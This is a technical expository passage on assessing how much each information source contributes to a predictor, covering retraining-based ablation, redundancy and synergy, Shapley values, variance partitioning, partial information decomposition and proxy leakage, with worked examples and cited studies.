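Three popular methods did worse than random choice. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better, although they start from the same gradients, which measure how sensitive the classifier's answer is to each pixel. Both compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients themselves, also did worse than random. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain the difference, but they noticed that the two successful methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

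One objection to retraining is that the retrained classifier is a different model, and may use clues that the original ignored. Suppose the original recognises a bird by its beak, and an attribution method correctly identifies the beak as important. A classifier trained on images without beaks can learn to use the feet or the plumage instead. Accuracy then hardly falls, so ROAR gives a bad score to a correct explanation. Hase and colleagues (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, make the general point that if the altered inputs had been in the training distribution, "we would be talking about a different model".

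A related result concerns deleting training examples instead of inputs. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) proves that deleting even an arbitrarily small part of the training data can lead a retrained model to learn features that the full model never had. The retrained model is therefore not always just the original with something removed.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the objection but reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model, and if it doesn't, they were either useless or redundant. But a fall shows only that the pixels held information about the label that the retrained model couldn't find elsewhere, and the original model may never have used that information.

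Song, Cha and Seo (2023) show in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that this problem occurs in practice. They blurred the importance maps that attribution methods produce. Blurring cannot add information about the classifier, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The shape of the removed area seems to be responsible. On bird photographs, a retrained classifier had 71% accuracy when half of the pixels were removed at random, but 28% when one random rectangle of the same area was removed. A rectangle can hide the whole bird, whereas scattered gaps are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels.

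This makes the ranking in the table less convincing. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may have done well partly because they remove compact regions, whether or not the classifier relied on those regions. ROAR is still a reasonable test of whether a method finds pixels that are hard to replace, but it is much weaker evidence about how the original classifier works.

### When an ablation cuts a shared path

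Retraining can also show that ablating the inputs of a frozen predictor removed more than the investigator intended. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, studied networks that label every position in a sequence. On real data, the networks had to identify which of two populations the DNA came from at each of 4,096 positions in a sequence from human chromosome 22. Tian built the sequences by joining pieces of real genomes, so the correct labels were known.

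The network is a stack of nine blocks. Its convolutions cover 9 positions with one block and 2,049 with all nine. Engineers call this span the receptive field and usually treat it as the limit of what the network can take into account. To find out how much the wider span contributed, Tian removed the eight blocks that provide it. This is a component ablation, but its purpose was to cut off an information source, the distant positions. It needs no replacement value because each block adds its output to its input, so the signal passes through when a block is missing.

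Removing the blocks from the trained network lowered its accuracy by 0.2919, from about 0.87 to 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. When Tian instead trained a one-block network from scratch, the drop in accuracy was only 0.0181. The drop without retraining was 16.1 times as large.

The discrepancy comes from the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. If *x*ₜ is the signal at position *t*, the layer outputs

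*z*ₜ = *γ*(*x*ₜ − *μ*)/*σ* + *β*

where *γ* and *β* are learned constants and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the signals. In this network, the layer calculates *μ* and *σ* over the whole sequence, so every output depends on every position, however short the reach of the convolutions. One distant position has a tiny effect on *z*ₜ, but the effects of all positions through *μ* and *σ* add up to as much as the direct effect of *x*ₜ, in the opposite direction.

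A summary of the whole sequence is very useful for this task. The label changes only 0.13 times per sequence on average, so most sequences come from a single population, and a network that identifies the population can label nearly every position correctly. Tian measured how much the summary can contribute, using artificial data for which the best possible accuracy is known. Where labels rarely changed, a one-block network reached an accuracy of 0.967. Perfect use of all 4,096 positions would give 0.976, and nine positions alone would give about 0.548.

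Each block contains two normalisation layers, so removing eight blocks also removed 16 of the network's 19 normalisation layers. The remaining weights had been trained with those layers and couldn't recover the summary without them. A one-block network trained from scratch learns to get the summary from its three normalisation layers. The loss of 0.2919 therefore includes damage to a path to the summary that doesn't need the long-range blocks.

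Tian checked this explanation on simulated genomes by changing only how the layers normalise. In the table, "channels" are the parallel signals the network carries at each position.

| What the layers average over | Summary of the sequence available? | Loss when blocks are removed | Loss when retrained without them | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | No | 0.4249 | 0.3740 | 1.1 |
| Channels, at each position separately | No | 0.4371 | 0.3741 | 1.2 |
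| Training batches, with fixed values at prediction time | No | 0.4662 | 0.3687 | 1.3 |
| The sequence | Yes | 0.4165 | 0.0424 | 9.8 |
| Channels and the sequence | Yes | 0.4099 | 0.0452 | 9.1 |

Without the shared path, the two ablations give nearly the same result. Tian attributes the remaining difference to the ordinary ways networks adjust, either through retraining or through surviving parts compensating for missing ones.

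The table also shows that the long-range blocks add about 0.37 when no summary is available, so the distant positions hold a lot of information. When the summary is available, the blocks add only about 0.045, because the summary already provides most of that information. The small refitted loss measures what the blocks add to this design, and would badly underestimate the value of the distant positions.

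The frozen ablation also gave a misleading trend. Tian repeated the comparison with fewer blocks removed and made the task harder by simulating populations that were more alike. In the frozen network, the share of above-chance accuracy that remained after the removal fell from 0.79 on the easiest task to 0.28 on the hardest. With retraining, it fell only from 0.97 to 0.90. A researcher with only the frozen results would have concluded that harder tasks depend much more on long-range blocks.

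These results come from three training runs per setting, and the real data come from one chromosome and one pair of populations. The effect also depends on labels that rarely change, and by about ten changes per sequence the summary has lost most of its ability to replace long reach. For networks of this kind, Tian recommends training another version that normalises each position separately and repeating the ablation on it. If the conclusion changes, the original ablation partly measured the normalisation path.

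### Predictors that are too expensive to retrain

LOCO requires an extra training run for every source. For a large language model, even one run is beyond most investigators.

For smaller networks, some approximations take less computation than full retraining. *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping* (2024) sets the source to a constant, continues training from the full model's weights, and stops early. In *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022) replace retraining with a linear approximation around the full model's weights. They prove that, with a strong enough penalty on changes to the weights, the error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* training cases. Both methods start from a model that learned to use the source. Without further training, the warm-start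 method would be a frozen ablation with a constant replacement, so stopping too soon tends to exaggerate how much removing the source harms prediction.

Some models can be refitted without changing their weights. A tabular foundation model reads a table of labelled cases as context and predicts new cases from it. To refit one, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen deleted a column from both the labelled cases and the new ones. When the outcome depended on products of inputs, the resulting LOCO rankings had an average correlation of 0.73 to 0.75 with the true ranking, compared with 0.65 to 0.71 for boosted trees. However, the repeated predictions took so much computation that the researchers had to limit the number of simulations.

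A language model that learns a task from examples in its prompt allows a similar comparison. Suppose the prompt contains the news, market price and outcome for each of twenty past bills, then the news and price for a new bill whose outcome the model must predict. Deleting only the new bill's price is a frozen ablation, because the model can still learn from the examples to rely on prices. Deleting the prices from the examples as well is closer to a refit, although the model keeps whatever it learned about markets in training.

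Without such examples, an investigator can still delete a document from the prompt and run the model again. The weights stay frozen, but a capable model may rely more on the remaining documents, as a skilled forecaster would. The measured drop in performance could then fall anywhere between the drop for a frozen predictor and the drop for a refitted one. The result applies to this model with this prompt, and doesn't show how well a model could do if its developers had trained it to work without that kind of document.

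### Training with inputs missing

A developer who plans to run ablations can prepare a model for them by hiding inputs at random during training. If the model is flexible enough and can detect which inputs are missing, it learns to predict well from each combination of inputs it may receive. In the correlated-inputs example, it would learn to predict *X*₁ + *X*₂ when it has both inputs and 1.9*X*₂ when *X*₁ is missing. Removing *X*₁ from this frozen model raises the error by 0.19, the same as with refitting, but requires one training run instead of many.

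A model that is too simple cannot fit both complete and incomplete inputs well. Suppose training sets each input to zero half of the time, independently, and the model must use one fixed weight per input whether or not the other is present. The best weight is then about 1.31. Excluding noise, the squared error is 0.37 with both inputs and 0.54 with one missing. The difference of 0.17 is close to the correct increase in error from removing an input, but the model now predicts worse in both conditions.

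*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) applies this kind of training to language models that classify text, by masking random words during fine-tuning. One of its tests masks every word, in which case a model should do as well as always guessing the most common class. Models fine-tuned only on complete texts did worse than that, so the masks were distorting their predictions, while models fine-tuned with masking passed. Fine-tuning with masking didn't reduce accuracy on complete texts, but it took roughly twice as many passes through the data and was unstable on two of the tasks. Masking the whole input is an easy test to run on other predictors too, although a model can pass it and still respond badly when only part of the input is missing.

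Training with masks also changes the model, so its ablation results don't necessarily apply to a version fine-tuned without them. This is less of a problem for predictors that encounter missing inputs in normal use. The weather model in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) represents each type of observation as zero wherever there are no measurements, for example between the strips that a satellite scans. To withhold a type of observation, the researchers set its representation to zero everywhere. But ordinary gaps cover only part of the globe, so losing a whole instrument may still be unlike anything the model saw in training.

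## What if two sources overlap, or only work together?

Retraining without one source measures how much worse the predictions get when that source is missing. The losses measured this way for each source are not necessarily shares of the total, because they can add up to less or more than it.

In the correlated-inputs example, where *Y* = *X*₁ + *X*₂ + noise, a model can predict only the part of the outcome that comes from the sum of the inputs, which has variance 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8. A model trained on either input alone predicts 1.9 times that input and explains 1.9² = 3.61 of this variance, which is the input's solo value. Removing either input from the full model reduces the explained variance by 0.19, as found earlier. Compared with the 3.8 that the inputs explain together, the two reductions add up to a tenth (0.38), while the solo values add up to nearly double (7.22). The two sources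 are redundant because they carry much of the same information about the outcome, so either can stand in for the other.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021) show in *Decorrelated Variable Importance* that in a linear model with two inputs, the increase in prediction error from removing one input falls to zero as the correlation between them approaches 1, however large that input's coefficient is. Someone who removed the inputs one at a time could then conclude that neither matters, although removing both would leave nothing to predict with.

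The opposite happens with an exclusive-or outcome, such as one that is 1 if exactly one of two fair coins lands heads and 0 otherwise. With no information, the best forecast is 50%, for a Brier score of 0.25. Seeing one coin doesn't help, because the outcome still depends on the other. Seeing both gives a perfect forecast, with a score of 0. Each coin alone therefore improves the score by 0, but removing either one from the pair worsens it by 0.25, so the two removal effects add up to twice the total improvement. This is synergy, where the sources together provide information that neither provides alone. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an encrypted letter and a second letter explaining how to decrypt it.

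| | Correlated inputs (variance explained) | Exclusive-or (fall in Brier score) |
|---|---|---|
| Solo value of each source | 3.61 | 0 |
| Removal cost of each source | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Value of both together | 3.8 | 0.25 |

With two sources, removal cost minus solo value is the same for both:

*v*(both) − *v*(1 alone) − *v*(2 alone) + *v*(neither)

This is −3.42 for the correlated inputs and +0.25 for the coins. A negative figure means redundancy outweighs synergy, and a positive one means the reverse. Zero could mean that neither is present or that they cancel out.

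The correlation between two sources doesn't determine whether they mostly overlap or mostly work together. If the inputs still have a correlation of 0.9 but the outcome is *X*₁ − *X*₂ + noise, the predictable variance becomes 0.2. Either input alone explains 0.01 of it, and removing either reduces the explained variance by 0.19, as before. Wind behaves a little like this because it depends on the difference in air pressure between two places. One barometer reading is little help in estimating that difference, even though neighbouring barometers nearly always agree.

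Statisticians call this pattern suppression. *What makes domain knowledge difficult?*, which used word frequencies to explain the difficulty of knowledge questions, found that combining highly correlated variables added relatively large explanatory power. Ridge regression, cross-validation and several other methods gave consistent results, which addresses some statisticians' suspicion that such effects come from unstable regressions. The paper also cites a review that found signs of suppression in a third of psychology publications.

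### Removing groups, and trying every combination

The simplest remedy for redundancy is to remove overlapping sources together. Removing both correlated inputs costs 3.8, which reveals what the separate removals hid. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, suggest building the group step by step:

1. Remove the source of interest and record the cost.
2. Add the remaining source that is most correlated with the group, remove the whole group and record the cost again.
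3. Continue until the group contains every source, and plot the cost against the size of the group.

If predictions get much worse when a second source is removed along with the first, that suggests the second was compensating for the loss of the first. But the additional drop also includes whatever the second source contributes by itself, and the total effect of removing a group doesn't show how much each source in it contributed.

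The procedure also relies on correlations between sources to reveal overlap, but these can miss it with as few as three sources. For example, two sources could be the results of separate fair coin tosses, and the third could be whether those results differ. No two of these sources are correlated, yet any two determine the third. Removing any one therefore doesn't make the prediction worse, whatever the outcome is, and a search for correlated pairs wouldn't find any sources to group.

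If we run the predictor with every combination of sources, we don't have to guess which ones to group. This gives a value *v*(*S*) for each combination *S*, like the eight Brier scores for the forecaster with news, a market price and bookmaker's odds. When we refit the predictor for each combination, we assume that it makes good use of whatever it receives.

Even the complete set of ablations can't always separate redundancy from synergy. Suppose a forecaster uses two reports to answer two yes-or-no questions, each as uncertain as a coin toss. In the first arrangement, each report answers a different question. In the second, both reports answer the first question, and each contains half of a code that gives the answer to the second question.

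| Reports she has | Total Brier score, separate answers | Total Brier score, shared answer and split code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Either one | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

In both arrangements, each report adds 0.25 to the score on its own, and removing it lowers the score by 0.25. The first arrangement has no overlap or synergy, while the second has substantial overlap and synergy that cancel out. Scoring the questions separately would reveal the difference here, but few outcomes divide so easily into parts.

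### Shapley values

Shapley values, which average what a source adds over all the orders of arrival, come from a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. For a source *i* among *n* sources, the formula, as *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) gives it, is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

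The sum runs over every set *S* that doesn't contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of sources in *S*. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

With two sources, each comes first in half of the orders, where it adds its solo value, and second in the other half, where it adds the amount lost when it is removed from the pair. In the correlated example, each input gets (3.61 + 0.19)/2 = 1.9, for a total of 3.8. In the exclusive-or example, each coin gets (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125, for a total of 0.25. The totals are now right, but both examples end in an even split, so Shapley values don't distinguish near-duplicate sources from sources that are useless alone.

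Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The sources' values must add up to the total. Two sources that add the same amount to every set must get the same value. A source that never adds anything must get zero. When two games are added together, such as the accuracy on two sets of questions, each source's value in the combined game must be the sum of its values in the two. Verdinelli and Wasserman doubt that these conditions suit prediction. They see no reason for importance to be additive when sources interact, or for a source's score to depend on how it performs in small, poor models that nobody would use. The loss from dropping a source has a plain meaning, but they find no comparable meaning for a Shapley value of 7.2.

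The forecaster's three sources show how the choice can affect a decision:

| Source | Solo value | Removal cost | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.070 | 0.005 | 0.033 |
| Odds | 0.065 | 0.002 | 0.029 |
| News | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

The news subscription has the lowest Shapley value, but losing it would do the most damage, so Shapley values are a poor guide for an editor choosing which subscription to cancel. They are better suited to tasks such as splitting a bonus among the suppliers according to what they jointly achieved.

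Even then, the split depends on how the investigator divides the information into sources. In the correlated example, suppose the supplier of *X*₁ registers the same feed again under another name. This adds no information, but *X*₁ and its copy now get 1.235 each, or 2.47 together, where *X*₁ alone got 1.9. The share of *X*₂ falls to 1.33. A copy can also get credit without affecting the outcome. If *Y* depends only on *X*₂, and *X*₁ always equals *X*₂, both get the same value. As Verdinelli and Wasserman argue, sharing credit among correlated inputs doesn't remove the effect of the correlation.

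Sharing credit helps when choosing what to keep. *Shapley Context Pruning* scores the sentences in a language model's context so that a program can discard the least useful ones before the model answers a question. If two sentences state the same necessary fact, removing either one alone has almost no effect, so a program that relied on single removals might discard both, but their Shapley values stay positive. The method estimates these values from randomly sampled orders, and it needed about 400 samples to find more of the relevant sentences than exact measurements of single removals did. Its default is 50 samples, and the paper calls removing one sentence at a time a reasonable choice when computing power is limited. The method also scores sets of sentences with a small trained network of about 3 million parameters, so the values reflect that network's estimates of usefulness.

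Refitting a statistical model for each sampled set takes much more computation. Verdinelli and Wasserman cite a result that the number of sampled sets must grow in proportion to the number of training cases, which can require thousands of refits.

Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer to take the correlation out of the measure. In 2021 they proposed estimating how much prediction error would rise without an input if that input kept its effect on the outcome but were independent of the other inputs. In the correlated example the answer is 1, whatever the correlation. But estimating this requires predictions for combinations of inputs that hardly ever occur, the same weakness that makes shuffling unreliable. In 2023 they therefore recommended a simpler correction, which divides the increase in error from removing an input by the part of that input's variance that the other inputs can't predict. In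 the example this gives 0.19/0.19 = 1, which is the squared coefficient. With perfectly correlated inputs it gives 0/0, which they consider appropriate because the data can't show which input matters. The corrected figure describes the relationship between the input and the outcome, so it no longer measures how much prediction error would rise if an editor cancelled a feed.

### Variance partitioning

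Shapley values hide the overlap by sharing it out. Variance partitioning reports it as a separate quantity. Statisticians developed the method for regression in the late 1960s under the name commonality analysis, and *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* notes that brain researchers use the same calculation. With two sources, as Capraro and Capraro (2001), in *Commonality Analysis*, set it out, three regressions give three parts:

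- **Unique to source 1** = *v*(both) − *v*(2 alone)
- **Unique to source 2** = *v*(both) − *v*(1 alone)
- **Common** = *v*(1 alone) + *v*(2 alone) − *v*(both)

Here *v* is the variance explained, so it is zero with no sources. Each source's unique part is the drop in *v* when that source is removed. In the correlated example, the unique parts are 0.19 each and the common part is 3.42, for a total of 3.8. Textbooks often draw the parts as overlapping circles.

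Overlapping circles can't represent the exclusive-or example, because the overlap would need a negative area. Measured by the fall in Brier score, the unique parts are 0.25 each, and the common part is 0 + 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The common part is redundancy minus synergy, so it is negative when synergy is larger. This can happen even when the outcome is a simple sum or difference. For *X*₁ − *X*₂, the common part is −0.18. A negative value therefore doesn't prove that the sources interact as they do in an exclusive-or.

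Capraro and Capraro describe a disagreement among statisticians about how to treat negative parts. In 1973, Beaton took them as a sign that variables predict better together, as when a runner needs both strength and speed but stronger runners tend to be slower. In 1999, Frederick recommended reading them as zero. Capraro and Capraro followed Frederick in their own study, which used three attitudes toward mathematics to predict the geometry and spatial scores of 287 sixth-grade pupils. On their main measure, confidence alone accounted for 18.8% of the variance, and the part common to all three attitudes was −1.1%. They argued that a negative value there made little sense. However, the seven parts add up to the 24.2% that the regression explained only if the −1.1% is kept, and with zero in its place they add up to 25.3%. A small negative estimate may well be due to chance, but replacing it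 with zero discards the only sign of synergy that the method can give.

In *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2026) applied the method to recordings from electrodes in the brains of nine epilepsy patients who listened to half an hour of a podcast. Other researchers had found that the internal signals of speech-recognition networks predict such brain activity well. To find out why, Shimizu and colleagues compared the networks with six sets of simpler features, such as sound frequencies, phonemes, and yes-or-no answers about the meaning of each word. The early layers of the networks shared nearly all of the explained variance with the simpler features, and the later layers still shared a large majority. The variance that only the networks explained was greater for later layers and larger networks.

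The shared part is overlap minus synergy, so any synergy would make the true overlap larger than reported. That would strengthen their conclusion that simple features account for most of the networks' success. The unique part is harder to interpret because it includes synergy. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations*, another brain study, warns that suppression between correlated predictors probably inflates its own estimates of unique variance. Shimizu and colleagues also set negative values of explained variance to zero, on the grounds that they have no interpretation. Applied to a shared part, that rule would hide any synergy strong enough to outweigh the overlap. They also used linear regression, so any information that a linear model couldn't extract counted as absent.

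The number of parts grows quickly with the number of sources. Three sources give 7 parts, four give 15, and the 22 feature sets in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* would give more than four million and require as many regressions. Capraro and Capraro repeat Frederick's advice to use no more than four predictors.

### Partial information decomposition

Can one measure redundancy and synergy separately, and not just the difference between them? Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed a framework for this in 2010, called partial information decomposition. It replaces accuracy with mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the outcome, measured in bits. Learning how a fair coin landed is worth one bit. With two sources, the framework divides the information into four parts:

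- Information from source 1 alone = redundancy + unique 1
- Information from source 2 alone = redundancy + unique 2
- Information from both = redundancy + unique 1 + unique 2 + synergy

In these equations, the solo value of source 1, in bits, is its unique information plus the redundancy. The loss from removing it is its unique information plus the synergy, so neither measurement isolates the unique information. The equations relate three measurable quantities to four unknowns, so they have no single solution without a separate measure of redundancy, as *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013) points out. Once redundancy is defined, subtraction gives the other three unknowns.

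Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on a definition. When the forecaster's two reports answer different questions, they have nothing in common, so one would expect zero redundancy and one unique bit from each. Williams and Beer's own measure instead finds one bit of redundancy, and therefore one bit of synergy and no unique information. It compares how much each report reveals, and both reveal one bit, though about different things. It gives the same result for the arrangement with a shared answer and a split code, where that result is reasonable.

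Critics responded with a rule that two independent sources must have no redundancy when the outcome simply consists of both of them. This rule conflicts with other attractive ones. For example, the answers to two yes-or-no questions form one of four combinations, which an investigator could relabel A, B, C and D. Standard information measures ignore labels, but without the original labels, the outcome can't be identified as a pair of separate answers. With three or more sources, no measure can satisfy the independence rule, ignore labels, keep every part non-negative and meet two of Williams and Beer's basic requirements. Some researchers accept negative parts and interpret them as misinformation, while others would let the measure depend on the labels.

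The disagreement affects even the correlated-inputs example. If the inputs and the noise follow normal distributions, several well-known measures set the redundancy equal to the smaller of the amounts of information the two inputs give alone. Both inputs are equally informative, so neither has any unique information. The entire loss in prediction from removing an input, which counts as unique in variance partitioning, then counts as synergy. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) describes another case in which four measures classify everything a single source reveals as redundant, while three others classify all of it as unique. A report of "30% redundancy" therefore means little without the name of the measure. Even with an agreed measure, the investigator would need a good estimate of how all the sources and the outcome vary together. The number of parts also rises quickly,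 from 4 with two sources to 18 with three and 166 with four.

One alternative avoids defining redundancy by assigning credit to combinations of sources. A method by Ay, Polani and Virgo, included in the software package dit, gives every set of sources a non-negative contribution. In the exclusive-or example, it assigns the whole bit to the pair of coins and nothing to either coin alone, whereas ordinary Shapley values split the bit evenly between them. But the method has no separate term for redundancy, so it still divides overlapping information among the sources that carry it.

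### Reconstructing hidden theorems

When a language model has several pieces of context, investigators usually test only a few of the possible combinations. In *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?*, LaHue, Burr and colleagues (2026) tested context with one piece missing and with one piece alone. They asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model, to guess each of 61 theorems from 12 mathematics papers, given the material that leads up to it.

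The same model first removed the theorem and its proof from the material and sorted the rest into six components, such as definitions, the mathematical objects under study, and structural constraints (the conditions those objects must satisfy). The sixth component, potential generalization axes, contained the model's own suggestions for directions a conjecture might take. The model then wrote 793 conjectures, one for each theorem under each of 13 conditions: with all six components, with each one missing, and with each one alone. A second language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored how well each conjecture aligned with the hidden theorem, from 0 to 1. With all six components, the average score was 0.607.

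| Component | Removal cost | Alignment with this component alone |
|---|---|---|
| Structural constraints | 0.087 | 0.348 |
| Definitions and notation | 0.034 | 0.397 |
| Local mathematical objects | 0.031 | 0.457 |
| Auxiliary objects | 0.028 | 0.270 |
| Ambient setting | 0.025 | 0.348 |
| Generalization axes | −0.034 | 0.266 |

The two columns have different components at the top. Local mathematical objects did best alone, but removing the constraints hurt performance most. LaHue and colleagues suggest that the objects indicate what the conjecture should be about, and the constraints help the model choose among the possible claims. But the evidence that the constraints play a special role is weak. After correction for testing six components, the *p*-value for the effect of removing them was .055, and removing any of the other components had no effect clearly different from zero.

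LaHue and colleagues call the components "largely complementary" because removing one usually did little harm, while keeping only one did a lot. The harm from keeping only one supports this in one sense, since even the best component alone fell 0.150 short of the full context. But removing one component also does little harm when components are redundant, and LaHue and colleagues write in their discussion that the components seem to overlap and partly compensate for one another.

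Adding up the columns helps to show whether the components mostly overlap or mostly work together. If they did neither, the drops in score from removing each one would add up to the value of the full context, and so would their solo values. Calculating these values requires the score with no context, which LaHue and colleagues didn't measure. Suppose it is no higher than 0.266, the lowest score for any component alone. The full context is then worth at least 0.607 − 0.266 = 0.341, but the drops add up to only 0.171. The solo values add up to at least 0.490, and they exceed the value of the full context for any no-context score in this range. The correlated inputs showed this same pattern and the exclusive-or showed the reverse, so on balance the six components overlap more than they work together.

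The same assumption weakens the case that constraints only become useful in combination. With a baseline of 0.266, their solo value is 0.082, almost the same as the 0.087 lost when they are removed. With a lower baseline, the solo value is the larger of the two. A larger overlap may still be hiding some synergy. Testing for it would require some of the 51 combinations that LaHue and colleagues left out, starting with the empty context and those that remove two or three components at once.

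A source's estimated contribution also depends on which score is used. Gemma also rated each conjecture's general quality, including clarity, plausibility and relevance. The average was 0.931 with the full context and 0.820 with the least helpful component alone. The model could write a decent conjecture from very little context, and the rest mainly helped it find the particular theorem that the paper proved.

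Some of the redundancy may come from hints about the answer. LaHue and colleagues compared the generalization axes with the hidden theorems and found that in 12 of the 61 cases, turning a question suggested by the axes into a statement would roughly reproduce the theorem. In another 24 cases, the axes strongly pointed toward the result. These hints don't seem to have helped much on average, since the axes had the lowest score alone and removing them slightly raised alignment. But the axes stayed in the prompt whenever the researchers removed one of the other components, so in cases where the axes gave the theorem away, they could have made up for the missing component.

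The model's memory could have had a similar effect. For the eight older papers, which DeepSeek-V4-Pro may have seen in training, removing a component changed alignment by about zero on average. For the four papers posted after its reported training cutoff, removing a component lowered alignment by 0.083 on average. The difference could be chance (*p* = .214), and the cutoff date comes from a third party. Still, one would expect such a difference if the model already knew some of the older theorems and needed less of the context to reconstruct them.

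## How does information from a removed source get back in?

In the theorem experiment of LaHue and colleagues, a component that sometimes gave away the hidden theorem stayed in the prompt while the researchers removed the others. This is a case of leakage: information from a supposedly removed source, or the answer itself, reaches the predictor by another route. It can happen because the remaining inputs reveal the removed one, because the removal leaves a trace, or because a source states the answer. (A language model may also remember a removed document from its training.)

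### Proxies

A proxy is a remaining input that lets a predictor partly recover the removed one. Suppose a lender's past decisions depended on applicants' ethnicity and otherwise on chance. The lender deletes ethnicity from its records and trains a model on the rest, including a zip code score whose correlation with ethnicity is 0.6. The model learns to use this score, which reproduces 0.6² = 36% of the variance that came from ethnicity, so deleting the column removed only 64% of that variance.

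Whether this is a problem depends on the question. An editor deciding whether to pay for the news can ignore the fact that the market price reflects it, since the forecaster will have the price anyway. But deleting the ethnicity column doesn't show how the lender would decide without any information about ethnicity. The same problem arises when researchers withhold a defendant's race from people who predict reoffending.

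Several weak proxies can together reveal much more about a removed source than any one of them does. An input that has a correlation of 0.3 with ethnicity explains 9% of the variance in ethnicity. If such inputs are related to one another only through ethnicity, ten of them together explain 50%, and fifty explain 83%. Checking the inputs one at a time would badly underestimate how much information about ethnicity remains.

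König, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)*, propose a way to find out which input carries a leak. In their example, a model uses zip code and job experience. Ethnicity is not an input, but it is associated with zip code. They distinguish two kinds of importance:

- **Direct importance** is how much the error falls when the investigator restores the true values of a scrambled input. Permutation importance is one version of it.
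- **Associative importance** is how much the error falls when the investigator scrambles all the inputs and then reconstructs them as well as a given variable allows. The variable need not be an input.

Ethnicity has no direct importance for this model but does have associative importance. Neither measure shows which inputs carry information about ethnicity into the prediction, so König and colleagues add two more. "AI via" (associative importance via an input) reconstructs only that input from ethnicity and leaves the others scrambled. "DI from" (direct importance from ethnicity) measures how much of an input's direct importance can be recovered by reconstructing that input from ethnicity.

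For example, suppose the outcome is the sum of a zip code score, an experience score and noise. The model adds the two scores, which are independent and each have variance 1. Ethnicity again has a correlation of 0.6 with the zip code score and is uncorrelated with the experience score. If each missing score is replaced with its average given the known inputs, the error, excluding noise, is 2 with no inputs and 1.64 with ethnicity alone.

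| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Direct importance of ethnicity | 0 |
| Associative importance of ethnicity | 0.36 |
| Part that enters via zip code | 0.36 |
| Part that enters via experience | 0 |
| Direct importance of zip code | 1 |
| Part that comes from ethnicity | 0.36 |

All of the leaked information about ethnicity comes from the zip code. The lender could stop the leak by dropping the zip code, but would also lose the 0.64 that is unrelated to ethnicity.

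König and colleagues tested the method on a simulated diagnosis of prostate cancer. Doctors relied for decades on a blood marker called PSA, which led to overtreatment. In the simulation, PSA had wrongly influenced the recorded diagnoses. The model received a better biomarker and the amount each patient cycled, but not PSA. Since cycling raises PSA, the model used cycling as a proxy for it and reproduced the old mistake. The method traced the influence of PSA to cycling and attributed all of cycling's importance to PSA, which suggests dropping cycling from the model.

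Both simulations use linear relationships and normally distributed noise, which make it easy to reconstruct one variable from another. The method also mixes inputs restored to different degrees, which can produce off-distribution inputs. It also requires the values of the removed variable, so a lender that has deleted ethnicity from its records can't use it to check whether ethnicity still affects its decisions.

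### Race in medical images

An X-ray has no separate race field to delete, and radiologists generally assume that they can't tell a patient's race from one. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a random patient from a group higher than a random patient outside it, where guessing gives 0.5. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, including on data from hospitals they had not trained on.

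The researchers then looked for the proxy. They tried to predict race from the obvious candidates without the image:

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

None of these comes close to the images themselves. The researchers also tried to destroy the information:

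- Removing the information about bone density left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95 to 0.96.
- Filtering out the broad shapes left performance high even when no anatomy was visible any more. Filtering out the fine detail reduced it substantially only when the image was already badly degraded.
- Adding noise reduced the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring to between 0.64 and 0.72.
- Covering the regions that an attribution method had highlighted still left an AUC of at least 0.67.
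- Shrinking the images to 4 by 4 pixels left performance better than chance.

When Gichoya and colleagues divided the image into nine parts, removing any one of them made little difference, and one part alone was usually almost as good as the whole image. The parts are so redundant that removing them one at a time doesn't show how much each contributes. Gichoya and colleagues could not identify any feature that explained the result, though they allow that a combination of many features could be partly responsible, much as fifty weak proxies can together reveal ethnicity.

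*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a different result for heart ultrasound. Networks could predict age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos, but predicted race less well and did not generalise well across institutions. The paper's experiments suggest that the networks predicted race from other characteristics that differ between the groups. The two results concern different kinds of image, so they don't contradict each other, but together they show that an investigator can't assume how much a given type of scan reveals. Both results establish only that information about race is available to a network trained to detect disease, not that the network uses it.

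### Traces of the removal

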